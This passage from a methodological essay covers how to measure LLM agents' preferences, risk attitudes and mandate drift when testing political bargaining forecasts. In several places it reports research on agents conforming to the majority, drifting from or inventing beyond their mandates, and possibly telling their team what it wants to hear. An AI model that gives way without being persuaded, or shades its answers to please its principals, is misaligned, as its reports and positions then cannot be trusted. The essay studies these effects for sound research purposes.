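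Persuasiveness should be tested separately, for example by having each budget agent argue alone with a neutral copy of the LLM that favours 50 percent. Suppose the research agent, which wants 80, moves the copy to 62, or 40 percent of the way, and the product agent, which wants 20, moves it to 44, or 20 percent of the way. Before concluding that the research agent is twice as persuasive, the experimenter should send the copy a demand with no argument. If that also moves it 20 percent of the way, the product agent's arguments added nothing to the copy's tendency to agree.

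This control matters because LLM agents often give in without being persuaded. *Digital Pantheon* cites work by Cui and colleagues (2025) on "silent agreement", in which agents in a debate adopt the majority's answer, and a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues (2026), in which LLMs drafting a consensus leaned towards the dominant party. In *Digital Pantheon*'s own early tests, a drafter without partisan training leaned towards moderate parties, even though it had the power indices. In each case, some positions gained influence that the rules had not given them, and a forecaster who entered only votes would miss it.

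### Utility Engineering

All these measurements assume that an LLM has preferences stable enough to measure. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers described 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth, and asked 23 LLMs which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each selected pair several times and in both orders, and recorded how often each LLM chose each outcome.

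They then fitted a utility to every outcome. In their model, an outcome's utility varies from one question to the next around a mean μ with a variance σ², and the LLM picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The chance that it picks x over y is

P = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has a mean of 1.0, y has a mean of 0.4 and both have a variance of 0.18, the fraction is 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1, and the LLM should pick x 84 percent of the time.

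These utilities fitted the choices of larger LLMs better than those of smaller ones. Larger LLMs also had fewer preference cycles, in which an LLM prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle. A weighted median or a Nash bargaining solution would mean little for an agent whose preferences were often cyclic.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether LLMs value gambles at their expected utility. Larger LLMs followed this rule more closely, but the test doesn't measure the attitude to risk that the forecasting models need.

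Finally, the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the LLM would save from a burning museum. The largest LLMs named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. That is well above chance when there are many paintings, but up to two in five answers still didn't match the fitted utilities.

The LLMs in the study date from 2023 and 2024, but the coherence also appears in newer ones. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven more recent LLMs and correctly predicted 94.4 percent of the choices not used in the fitting.

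### Objections to the method

Some LLMs pick "A" whichever outcome it stands for, and others always pick "B". Mazeika and colleagues found this pattern even in the best LLMs when preferences were weak, and they interpret it as expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow a tie. Averaging over both orders turns the pattern into an even split, and the fitted utilities then predict other choices much better. This supports their interpretation, but an LLM that didn't understand the question might behave the same way. In a negotiation, the experimenter can distinguish indifference from misunderstanding by widening the gap between the outcomes. An agent that always picks "A" when choosing between 40 and 45 percent may not care about five percentage points. If it still does so between 40 and 90 percent, it probably isn't following its mandate. The experimenter could also allow "no preference"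 as an answer.

Measured preferences may also depend on how the questions are worded. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025), a study of moral preferences, notes that most evaluations use a single phrasing, and finds inconsistencies when it uses several. Mazeika and colleagues had found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini barely changed when they rephrased the questions, asked them in seven languages, added typing errors or placed them in software engineering logs.

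Those changes all left the LLM's task the same. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five LLMs to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes stayed much the same, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But on average 60.8 percent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. When one of the LLMs compared countries in a related test, changing the task produced significant differences in 37 percent of comparisons, while rephrasing the question did so in only 10 percent.

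The rates at which the LLMs traded one outcome for another were less stable than the rankings. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate in any context was 2.47 times the lowest. An agent that gives up 10 points on issue A for 5 on issue B in a questionnaire has a rate of 2. If its rate varied that much, it could be as high as 4.9 in the negotiation, or as low as 0.8, in which case A would matter more than B. Trhlik and colleagues asked about lives, money and wars rather than budgets, and a rate can vary widely when one of the outcomes has a utility near zero. Still, their results are a good reason to elicit inputs with the same prompt the agent will have in the negotiation.

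More capable LLMs may need this precaution most. Of the five LLMs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, was the least sensitive. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) also found that the frontier models in its sample were the most sensitive, and suggests that they may be inferring what the user believes and wants. An agent might treat a question about its preferences as a hint about what its team would like to hear.

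In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a stricter test. They took 100 of the *Utility Engineering* outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and had LLMs choose between each version and the same 30 unrelated statements. A seven-version series passed if the LLM never chose a more attractive version less often than a less attractive one against the same statement. On average across 16 LLM configurations, only 59.5 percent of the series passed, and the best configuration reached 80.1 percent.

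Letting the LLMs reason before answering helped more than using a larger model. Reasoning raised the pass rate of GPT-5.4 from 41.3 to 58.6 percent and that of its smallest version, GPT-5.4 Nano, from 25.3 to 58.2 percent. A series fails the test if it dips even slightly at any point. Most series rose overall, so the LLMs were responding to the improvements, though not reliably at every step.

When the LLMs compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97.3 percent of the time. Settlements on a single scale are similar because 60 percent differs from 50 percent in only one respect. Trades between issues are more like the comparisons with unrelated statements. An experimenter can therefore expect to measure an agent's best point on one issue more reliably than its weights across several. This is another reason to start with a single issue, and to measure salience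 by counting messages rather than with a questionnaire.

Asking an agent to rate its salience from 0 to 100 is even riskier. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether LLMs' average valuations in dollars could all come from one stable utility function and found that they could not.

### From preferences to actions

Even consistent answers may not predict what an agent does. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which show in their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to LLMs. A forecaster needs the preferences an agent acts on in the talks.

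Abels and colleagues also gave the LLMs from their games 15 sets of choice tasks, most of them from behavioural economics, and compared the results. LLMs with no assigned priorities valued a partner's earnings about as much as their own in the tasks, but gave them almost no weight in the games. A forecaster who relied on the tasks would have expected much more generous agents. Estimates from one game did help to predict behaviour in the others, so the best way to measure an agent's position, salience and influence may be to let it play a short practice negotiation with different numbers.

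Zhou and Ackerman tested whether LLMs work harder for outcomes they prefer. The LLMs wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the LLM had ranked either high or low. Other LLMs judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first entry won |
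|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Explicit call for effort against no such call | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference, although the judges could recognize better work, since they favoured the entries written after a call for effort. This suggests that to set salience, the experimenter should call for effort in the mandate ("this matters more to us than anything else this month") rather than expect the agent's preferences to produce it.

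*Value Leakage* (2026), however, found that how long LLMs persist in a task that leads to a donation depends on who receives the money. Zhou and Ackerman measured the quality of a single piece of writing, but negotiation depends more on persistence. If default preferences affect how long an agent keeps going, they could affect how long it holds out for 40 percent, even if they don't improve its arguments.

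### Agents that drift from their mandates

An agent can also start with the right position and lose it during the talks. To prevent this, *Digital Pantheon* retrained its LLM in two rounds for each party.

An LLM used each passage of a party's manifesto to write a citizen's question, an answer in the party's voice, and a competent alternative that was either non-committal or from an opposing ideology. The first round of training made the party's answers more likely. The researchers thought an agent trained only this way might fall back on neutrality when challenged, so they added a second round, direct preference optimization, which trained the model to favour the party's answer over the alternative. During the talks, the software also inserted up to five relevant manifesto passages into an agent's prompt on every turn.

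About 57 percent of the provisions in the final agreements came from a manifesto, either intact or weakened, and another 14 percent combined the commitments of several parties. But 22 percent had no source in any manifesto or opening statement, so the agents had invented them during the talks. An LLM classified the provisions, and human experts have not checked its classifications. The researchers also didn't run the same talks with agents that had only a prompt, so the study can't show how much drift the training prevented.

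Training an agent's preferences may also change its answers more than its behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small LLM to choose as a simulated citizens' assembly would, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. But in open-ended questions, it named its highest-utility option 30.0 percent of the time, down from 36.6. Retraining also complicates a first test, because separately trained agents are no longer copies of one LLM and may differ in how well they argue. *Digital Pantheon* also rewarded combative rhetoric, which could make an agent less willing to compromise than its mandate requires.

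*Digital Pantheon* also distinguishes commitments that a party weakened before the talks from those it weakened during them. If the finance agent's mandate is 40 and it opens at 50, the forecaster can enter 50. If it opens at 40 and later accepts 50, it may have made a concession, which the forecasting model is supposed to predict, or it may have changed its mind.

The experimenter can tell whether an agent has conceded or drifted by repeating the indifference questions after the talks. If the agent is still indifferent between 20 and 60, its best point is still 40, so it has made a concession. If it is now indifferent between 30 and 70, its best point has moved to 50, so it has drifted. The expected-utility model can't make this distinction, because after each round it measures a party's utility from its latest position and discards the earlier one. An agent that drifts may therefore fit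 the model better than one that keeps to its mandate, so an accurate forecast would not show that the agents had kept to theirs.

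## Measuring an LLM agent's attitude to risk

The table for the ten-state game lists each agent's position, number of votes and stake, but not its attitude to risk. The expected-utility model derives a risk exponent for each agent from those inputs. With LLM agents, researchers can instead offer gambles and see which ones the agents take.

### From a lottery to an exponent

Economists usually measure attitude to risk by offering a choice between a lottery and a certain payment, then raising the payment until the person switches. Suppose the lottery offers a 50 percent chance of $1,000 and otherwise nothing, and an agent switches to the certain payment once it exceeds $400. The lottery pays $500 on average, so the agent will give up an average of $100 to avoid the gamble.

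To turn the $400 into an exponent, assume that an amount of money x has a utility of x^a. At $400 the agent is indifferent, so the two options have the same utility:

0.5 × 1,000^a = 400^a

Dividing both sides by 1,000^a gives 0.5 = 0.4^a, so a = ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.4 = 0.76. An agent that valued the lottery at $500 would have an exponent of 1, and one that valued it at more would have an exponent above 1.

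A forecaster can't enter the lottery exponent of 0.76 in the political model, because an exponent below 1 means caution in the lottery but boldness in the model. The lottery exponent applies to the agent's gains, while the exponent in the formulas that Scholz and colleagues reconstructed applies to a loss, the distance between the settlement and what the agent wants. With 0.76 in the model, this cautious agent would need only a 41 percent chance of winning to challenge a rival who is at the other end of the scale and certain to resist. A risk-neutral agent would need 50 percent.

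The direction is easy to correct. If $1,000 is at distance 0 from what the agent wants and nothing is at distance 1, then $400 is at distance 0.6. The agent is indifferent when 0.6^r = 0.5, which gives r = 1.36. With that exponent, the agent would need a 61 percent chance of winning.

But 1.36 still describes an attitude to money, and people can be bold on one scale and cautious on another. O'Neill gives the example of someone who invests $10,000 for ten years and values an annual interest rate i at i^1.5. This investor would, for instance, prefer an even chance of 5 or 15 percent to a certain 10 percent, which looks bold when outcomes are measured in interest rates. The same gamble pays $28,372 on average after ten years, yet the investor would rather have a certain $27,500, which looks cautious when outcomes are measured in dollars.

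The experimenter should therefore ask about settlements instead of dollars. Germany's agent, which wants a delay of 48 months, could choose between a guaranteed delay and an even chance of 48 or 120 months. If it is indifferent when the guaranteed delay is 91 months, its exponent is 1.36, which the model can use without conversion.

This number may still differ from the derived exponent, which reflects how exposed an agent is to challenges from the others.

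### Lotteries, surveys and advice

A lottery score helps a forecaster only if it predicts what the agent does in other situations. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) tested this on 54 LLMs released between January 2025 and July 2026, and on 547 people. It used lotteries, surveys and personal dilemmas, such as whether to pay for training in a new career. One survey asked how likely respondents were to take a skydiving class or go whitewater rafting.

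The researchers first removed LLMs that reasoned poorly about risk or answered too inconsistently. In the lotteries, for example, a coherent LLM should switch to the certain payment once it is high enough, and not switch back as it rises further. Only 29 of the 54 LLMs passed, even with lenient cutoffs. More capable LLMs were more coherent on all eight measures, so this problem may shrink, but two of seven newer LLMs they tested later also failed. An experimenter should run such checks before fitting an exponent, because the formula produces a number even from random answers.

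Among the 29 LLMs, survey answers predicted how risky an LLM's advice on the dilemmas was, but lottery choices did not. The survey also predicted which advice the LLMs preferred when they compared a bold reply with a cautious one. It accounted for 28 percent of the variation among LLMs, compared with 2 percent among people. That is a strong result for a questionnaire, but it leaves most of the variation among LLMs unexplained.

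The small lotteries, with a prize of $10, failed partly because many LLMs treated them as arithmetic. Fourteen of the 29 LLMs scored exactly the same as a program that always picks the option with the higher average payout. Prizes of $1,000 or more revealed differences between LLMs, but the scores still didn't predict their advice. On average, the LLMs valued these larger lotteries at 32 percent less than their average payout. The agent in the example above is less risk-averse, with a valuation 20 percent below the average payout.

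Some LLMs were bold on one kind of question and cautious on another. Claude Opus 5 gave a fairly adventurous answer to a survey question about whitewater rafting. But it recommended a certain $30,000 over a lottery with a 1 percent chance of $10 million, which is worth $100,000 on average. Grok 4.20 was bold on both questions. Fish and colleagues suggest that the survey may measure openness to experience in LLMs like Claude, while the lotteries measure caution about money.

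People are inconsistent in similar ways. *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited* describes an experiment in which the ranking of participants from cautious to bold changed between an auction and another pricing task.

The 29 LLMs are also a smaller sample than they seem, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made 23 of them, and LLMs from the same company tended to have similar scores. Five of the newer LLMs fitted the survey's trend loosely, which is somewhat reassuring. None of this involved bargaining, so an experimenter can't assume the survey would predict how an agent negotiates either.

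### Does the attitude carry over between tasks?

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, measured risk-taking through actions instead of lotteries. Six LLMs and 100 people steered a simulated drone through hidden winds, decided how urgently emergency patients needed care, and divided money among safer and riskier investments. In each task, the models and people rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted the decisions into five levels from cautious to aggressive.

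An agent may make a reckless decision because it accepts a danger it recognizes or because it fails to recognize the danger. Sun and colleagues used the danger ratings to compare decisions at the same perceived danger, so their score reflects only the first cause.

Five of the six LLMs ranked in the same order, from most cautious to most aggressive, in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the most aggressive with the drone and the most cautious with patients and investments. With all six included, the rank correlation between the drone task and each of the others was only 0.33, which could easily occur by chance.

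The pattern is probably real, although the researchers left out Grok 4 after seeing its results, which would normally be a reason for suspicion. If the tasks had nothing in common, the chance that any five of the six LLMs would keep the same order throughout would be at most 1 in 2,400. But six LLMs are too few to show how common exceptions are. With one exception in six, the true share could be anywhere from less than 1 percent to 64 percent.

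An experimenter may not be able to spot the exceptions in advance. Grok 4 was erratic even within a task. Qwen3-Max was too, with danger ratings that varied widely for the same drone conditions, yet it kept its place in the order. An LLM's sensitivity to rising danger also didn't carry over between tasks. Exponents estimated from gambles over budgets could therefore rank the agents correctly for another negotiation but mispredict the size of their concessions.

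Both studies found that LLMs differ from each other less than people do. In Fish and colleagues' data, the standard deviation among LLMs was less than half the human figure on the survey, about a third in the choice between bold and cautious advice, and a tenth in the small lotteries. These ratios somewhat exaggerate the difference, because each LLM answered every question several times, which averages out its random variation, while each person answered once. The small lotteries also make LLMs look alike because so many of them did the same calculation.

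Because the differences are small, there may be little for a risk term to explain in negotiation. All ten agents in the ten-state game are copies of one LLM, so any differences in their attitudes to risk must come from their roles. Yet the derived exponents always run from 0.5 to 2. Small differences alone aren't enough reason to set every exponent to 1, though, because caution shared by all the agents could affect the settlement.

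### Risk in bargaining

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured an LLM's attitude to risk and then used the measurement to predict how it bargains. The closest precedent is an experiment with people, Dickinson's *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes*, in which 63 pairs made lottery choices and then bargained over money for 15 rounds. In ten of the rounds, a random draw decided the result if the pair couldn't agree, and Dickinson asked both sides beforehand what they expected the draw to give them.

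Optimism about the draw predicted which pairs failed to agree. Attitude to risk did not, though cautious sellers settled for somewhat less. Dickinson points out that caution and pessimism are hard to tell apart. If failing to agree means an even chance of 100 or 200, a risk-neutral bargainer with accurate beliefs will accept 150. A cautious one might accept 146, but so would a risk-neutral one who thought the odds of getting 200 were slightly worse than even. The experimenter should therefore ask each LLM agent, before every vote, how likely it thinks its preferred figure is to win.

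An agreeable agent can also look cautious. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that LLMs tended to make concessions and offers designed to win acceptance. Agents based on GPT-4o earned about as much as people, but people insisted more on fair exchanges. To find out why an agent concedes, the experimenter can run a version of the game in which the agent loses nothing if bargaining fails. A cautious agent should then hold out for more, while an agreeable one will probably keep conceding.

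Assigning an agent a persona may not give it the risk attitude the experimenter wants. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, the age, gender, education, income and city of people who had taken lottery surveys. Both models were more cautious than the people they portrayed. For participants in Hong Kong and Nanjing, they were also less accurate in Chinese than in English.

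In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), LLM agents set the lowest price they would accept in an auction. A higher minimum earns more if somebody bids enough, but raises the chance of no sale. Agents told to seek risk set higher minimums. Agents told to avoid it set about the same minimums as agents given no instruction, which suggests that the agents were already cautious. An experimenter who wants agents to differ in their attitude to risk should therefore make some bolder rather than make others more cautious.

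Even a correct measurement doesn't show whether caution helps or hurts a negotiator. It hurts in the Nash bargaining solution, where two agents with lottery exponents of 0.76 and 1 who divide $1,000, and get nothing if they fail to agree, receive $431 and $569 respectively. Volij and Winter (2002) note that such results depend on somewhat restrictive assumptions.

One of those assumptions is that everyone must consent. *The Role of Risk Preferences in Bargaining* (Harrington, 1990) analysed bargaining among several parties when a proposal needs less than unanimous support. Attitude to risk then affects a party's chance of being in the winning coalition as well as the lowest offer it will accept. Harrington found that being relatively cautious is an advantage when the parties' preferences aren't too different. A proposer who needs only a majority has reason to include a party that will accept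 less, and the parties left out may get nothing. The ten-state game uses majority voting, so caution could help an agent there even though it could hurt the agent under unanimity.

### Comparing three risk terms

To test whether accounting for attitude to risk improves the forecast, the experimenter can compute the forecast with every exponent set to 1, with the derived exponents, and with exponents measured from gambles over settlements. The experimenter keeps everything else the same, including the number of rounds and the rule for choosing among offers.

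The three versions can differ sharply. The table compares the earlier results for Germany and the UK with one that uses measured exponents, again with Q set to 1. The last row shows the result if both agents are as cautious as the one that valued the $1,000 lottery at $400.

| Risk term | Exponents (Germany, UK) | Expected utilities (Germany, UK) | Forecast for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1 | −0.07, 0.64 | Germany concedes 0.67 years |
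| Derived | 1.12, 2 | −0.23, −0.36 | Stalemate, nobody moves |
| Measured | 1.36, 1.36 | −0.51, 0.20 | Germany concedes all 6 years |

In the last row, both agents value the status quo at 0.44 instead of 0, which lowers what each expects from a challenge. Germany's expected loss is now larger than the UK's expected gain, which the model classifies as a capitulation. This is odd because the UK has also become less eager to fight.

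The forecast is also very sensitive to the measurement. If both agents valued the lottery at between $433 and $500, Germany would make a partial concession. Between $359 and $433 it would concede everything, and below $359 it would concede nothing. The lists that Fish and colleagues used for the $1,000 lotteries rise in steps of $10, so a difference of one step could change the forecast from a complete concession to none. If their LLMs' average scores applied to this lottery alone, the valuations would range from $245 to $475, which covers all three outcomes. The experimenter should therefore enter the whole range of exponents consistent with an agent's answers and report the range of forecasts.

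As with the other inputs, each agent should respond to the gambles with the full prompt for its role. That prompt tells the agent to finish with as many points as possible, and points fall in proportion to distance. The agent may therefore calculate the expected points of each gamble, as many LLMs did with the small lotteries, and choose as a risk-neutral agent would. The version using measured risk attitudes would then give the same forecast as the version with no risk term.

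The experimenter can also look for risk-taking in pilot runs of the game. Suppose there is no agreement by the seventh of the eight rounds, and 84 months comes up for a vote. Germany would earn 40 points if this passed. If it votes no, it might get 48 months in the last round, worth 80 points, or it might get nothing. If Germany votes no only when it puts its chance of getting 48 months above 60 percent, it is cautious, because a risk-neutral agent would vote no at any chance above 50 percent. If this caution doesn't match the agent's answers about gambles, the pilot run is the better guide.

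A further set of runs can test the derived exponents against the measured ones. The experimenter adds one sentence to Germany's mandate, telling it to take chances, and keeps every position, vote and stake the same. The derived exponents therefore don't change, but Germany's measured exponent should fall. If the settlement then changes as the model with measured exponents predicts, attitude to risk affects the outcome and the derived exponent does not capture it.

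The derived version might make the best forecasts even if all the agents turn out to be equally cautious. Its exponents would then reflect something other than risk, most likely salience, since the formula gives low exponents to parties that care little about the issue. The experimenter can check by shuffling the derived exponents among the ten states and recomputing the forecast. If the shuffled exponents predict the settlement just as well, the derived values contain no useful information about the individual agents.

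## Fitting the model to the runs and scoring it

Once the experimenter has measured the inputs, every model can produce its forecast before the agents exchange a message. The test then has five steps:

1. Write down each model's forecast for each case, along with every setting behind it.
2. Have the agents negotiate each case several times.
3. Compare the settlements with the forecasts, without changing anything.
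4. On some of the cases, adjust the inputs that nobody could measure until the model fits as closely as it can.
5. Keep those adjusted inputs and forecast the remaining cases.

Step 3 tests whether the model, as it stands, predicts LLM agents, and step 5 tests whether it would with better inputs. A model could fail the first test and pass the second if, for example, salience affects LLM agents less than it affects ministers. The experimenter should decide beforehand how many runs to do, which measure of error to use and how to treat talks that fail, because each of these choices can change which model scores best.

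### Scoring one case

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose ten LLM agents negotiate the emissions case thirty times and always reach a deal. The settlements average 7.5 years, with a standard deviation of 0.6.

| Forecast | Years | Distance from the average settlement | Typical error on a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 7.39 | 0.11 | 0.6 |
| Weighted median | 7 | 0.50 | 0.8 |
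| Published forecast | 8.35 | 0.85 | 1.0 |

The average of the thirty runs has a standard error of 0.6 ÷ √30, or 0.11 years, so the average over infinitely many runs would probably lie between 7.28 and 7.72 years. The weighted mean falls inside that range, and the other two forecasts fall well outside it. The published forecast was the closest of the three to the real states' settlement of 8.83 years but the furthest from the agents' average.

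The last column gives the square root of the average squared error. Because the runs differ from each other, no single number could get this error below about 0.6. The weighted mean is almost as accurate as a single number can be, even though many runs end half a year or more away from it.

An average can also hide a pattern. If 18 runs ended at exactly 7 years and 12 at 8.25, the average would still be 7.5 and the standard deviation about 0.6. The weighted median would then be exactly right in 60 percent of the runs, and the weighted mean in none. The weighted median would also have the smaller average error per run, 0.50 years against 0.58, if the experimenter didn't square the errors. So the experimenter should publish all thirty settlements as well as their average.

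### Why thirty runs are still one case

All thirty runs use the same positions, saliences, instructions and LLM. If the weighted mean happens to suit this arrangement of ten states, it will do well in every run. More runs would give a more precise average for this case, but they wouldn't show how well the model predicts other cases. They also couldn't distinguish agents that follow the median voter from agents that simply split the range in half, because the weighted median in the emissions case, 7 years, is also the midpoint of the scale.

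The same number of negotiations measures a model's average error much more precisely when it covers more cases. Suppose the model's error varies between cases with a standard deviation of 1 year, on top of the 0.6 years between runs. The standard error of its average error is then √(1² ÷ cases + 0.6² ÷ total runs). This is 1.01 years for thirty runs of one case, 0.33 years for three runs of each of ten cases, and 0.21 years for one run of each of thirty cases.

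Some repetition is still necessary, because otherwise the experimenter can't separate a model's mistakes from the agents' randomness. For each of their games, Abels and colleagues drew 500 scenarios, ran 100 of them ten times each and ran the other 400 once. They estimated the uncertainty in their scores by bootstrapping, which means recomputing a score many times on random resamples of the data. They resampled whole scenarios instead of single rounds, and the experimenter here should likewise resample whole cases, each with all its runs. Treating 300 runs of ten cases as 300 separate results would make the reported margin of error much too small. The two versions of the emissions game with different stakes for Greece are nearly the same case, so they should count as one.

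### When there is no deal

When talks fail, there is no settlement to compare with the forecast. Leaving out the failed runs makes a model look more accurate than it is if those are the runs it would have got wrong. In the budget meeting, failure carries over last month's 35 percent, which is a point on the scale, but in the ten-state game failure means no rule at all. It is cleaner to forecast the probability of a deal and, separately, the terms if there is one.

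The Brier score is suited to forecasts of whether a run ends in a deal. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting a deal as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. If only 24 of the thirty runs end in a deal, a forecaster who gave each run a 0.8 probability of a deal scores 0.16, and one who gave 0.9 scores 0.17. The expected-utility model always produces a settlement, which amounts to a forecast of 1, so it scores 0.20.

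*When LLM Agents Negotiate* scores the deal itself, the number of rounds, and the share of value the two sides realize, with and without the loss from delay. A political model that works in rounds could also forecast the number of rounds.

Agreement and terms are related even when they are scored separately. In the ultimatum game, one side makes a single offer and both get nothing if the other refuses, so a proposer who fears a refusal will offer more. *A Statistical Model of the Ultimatum Game* (Ramsay and Signorino, 2009) derives an estimator for this game that treats the observed behaviour as an equilibrium between players with private information.

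Some apparent refusals are only software faults. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their earlier study, in which seven LLMs played 1,855 games. They had limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (word fragments). Some LLMs used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so the software filled in a fixed move. It filled in 1,274 of the 1,280 moves recorded for Kimi K2 in a bluffing game. In a prisoner's dilemma, the software counted an empty answer as betrayal. In an auction, it entered the equilibrium bid, so an LLM that hadn't answered appeared to bid perfectly.

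The first version also reported that the LLMs' bluffing converged on the theoretical rate. Much of that convergence came from the filled-in moves, and the theoretical rate was wrong for the game the LLMs actually played. The program that runs the ten-state game should therefore mark every empty or unreadable answer, and the experimenter should report results with and without the affected runs.

### Adding noise

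Taken literally, a model that forecasts 7.39 years gives every other settlement a probability of zero. A single run that ends at 7.6 years therefore refutes it, and equally refutes models that forecast 7 or 8.35. To compare models that are all slightly wrong, the experimenter has to add a noise term. The simplest version treats each settlement as the forecast plus a random error. This is enough to score the models, but it doesn't explain why the runs differ.

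Quantal response puts the noise into the agents' choices instead. Agents choose better options more often, but not always. The usual formula for the probability of choosing option a is

P(a) = exp(λ × u(a)) ÷ Σ exp(λ × u(b))

where u(a) is the expected utility of option a and the sum covers all the options. The precision, λ, sets how closely choices follow utility. At 0 the agent chooses at random, and as λ grows it chooses the best option almost every time. With two options, A and B, the formula becomes

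P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−λ × (u(A) − u(B))))

In the ten-state game, Belgium earns 40 points at 84 months and 20 at 120. If λ is 0.05, the exponent is −0.05 × 20 = −1, and Belgium votes for 84 months with a probability of 0.73. The probability is 0.85 for Greece, whose payoffs differ by 35 points, and 0.56 for Ireland, whose payoffs differ by only 5. An agent's vote is therefore less predictable when the difference between its payoffs is smaller.

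Noise can change which option is likely to win as well as scatter the results. The 33-to-30 majority for 84 months depends on all seven of its supporters, because a switch of even Luxembourg's two votes would reverse the result. With the same λ for every state, 84 months wins about 44 percent of the time when λ is 0.05 and about 92 percent when it is 0.5. This calculation assumes that the agents' lapses are independent, which is doubtful for ten copies of one LLM. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) proposes a version of quantal response equilibrium in which players' choices can be correlated.

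The experimenter estimates λ by finding the value that gives the observed choices the highest probability, or likelihood. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, point out that the formula gives every option some chance, so the likelihood is never zero. They also note that λ is in units of inverse utility. If the experimenter multiplies all the points by ten and the agents behave as before, the estimate of λ falls to a tenth. Pechon-Elkins and Chun add that, for LLMs, λ is confounded with the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly an LLM picks its words. Estimates from games with different payoffs or temperatures are therefore not comparable.

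Votes are easy to model because each agent can compare two known payoffs. Proposals are harder because an agent has to anticipate the others' noisy votes. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player's expectations match the others' noisy behaviour, so the experimenter has to solve for all the players at once. A common shortcut uses the observed frequencies in place of the players' expectations. Bland and Turocy found that this discards the strategic structure of the game and can misrepresent how well the theory fits, especially when equilibrium play involves randomizing. In *Strategic Interaction and the Statistical Analysis of International Conflict* (1999), Signorino had similarly criticized political scientists for using standard regressions that generally left out the interdependence in their own theories of war.

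### What the runs can identify

The data identify an input if different values of it would lead to different results. The runs cannot identify the absolute level of influence, because the model uses influence only to weigh parties against each other. Doubling every state's influence doubles both sides of every contest, so Germany's chance against the UK stays at 0.425. The experimenter has to fix one state's influence, such as Germany's, and estimate the others relative to it.

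An experimenter also can't use settlements to estimate influence and salience separately where only their product matters, as it does in the votes and the chances of winning. In the equations that Scholz and colleagues reconstructed, salience appears alone only in the chance that a challenged party resists. With everyone neutral to risk and Q at 1, lowering Germany's salience from 80 to 40 would raise the UK's expected utility of challenging it from 0.64 to 1.32. By the reconstructed formula, Germany's concession would shrink from 0.67 years to 0.32. An experimenter could use that difference to estimate salience separately, but the estimate would depend entirely on a concession formula that may be wrong.

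Changing the game is more reliable. One version halves Germany's votes from 10 to 5, and another halves its stake from 80 to 40. Both changes raise the weighted mean from 7.39 to 7.74 years. But if the agents vote strictly by their payoffs, 120 months beats 84 by 30 votes to 28 in the first version and loses by 30 to 33 in the second. A settlement that moved equally in both versions would support multiplying influence by salience. If it moved only when Germany lost votes, the agents would be following the voting rule.

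The choice of cases also determines what the experimenter can learn. Suppose each party's weight is its influence times its salience raised to a power k, and k is the only free parameter. The usual weighted mean has k = 1, and setting k = 0 leaves salience out. For the emissions case, the weighted mean is 7.39 years with k = 1 and 7.48 years with k = 0. The difference is smaller than the standard error of 0.11 in the invented example, so thirty runs can't distinguish them.

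A better case would have two camps with equal influence, one at 4 years with a salience of 90 and the other at 10 years with a salience of 30. The forecast is 5.5 years if k is 1, 7 if k is 0, and 8.5 if k is −1. A k of −1 means that parties that care more concede more, as Schneider and colleagues argue.

Some explanations are hard to tell apart even with good cases. In *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) found that LLMs sometimes made very generous offers in the ultimatum game because of the risk of rejection. An analyst who looked only at the offers would have attributed them to altruism. In the ten-state game, each agent states its chances of winning before a vote, and these estimates can help distinguish such motives.

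Before fitting the model to the agents' settlements, the experimenter can test the fitting method on simulated data. This involves generating settlements from known values of k and λ, adding noise and trying to recover those values. If the method can't recover them from data generated by the model, its estimates from real runs can't be trusted.

### Models that researchers have fitted to LLM play

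Abels and colleagues made the most complete recent attempt, estimating both what an agent values and how imperfectly it pursues those values. Besides precision, their model has terms for discounting later rounds, looking only one step ahead, repeating the last move and choosing at random. It predicted play in new scenarios better than a version that fixed the agents' preferences at those in their instructions and fitted only the imperfections, and better than a version that fitted the preferences but assumed nearly perfect play.

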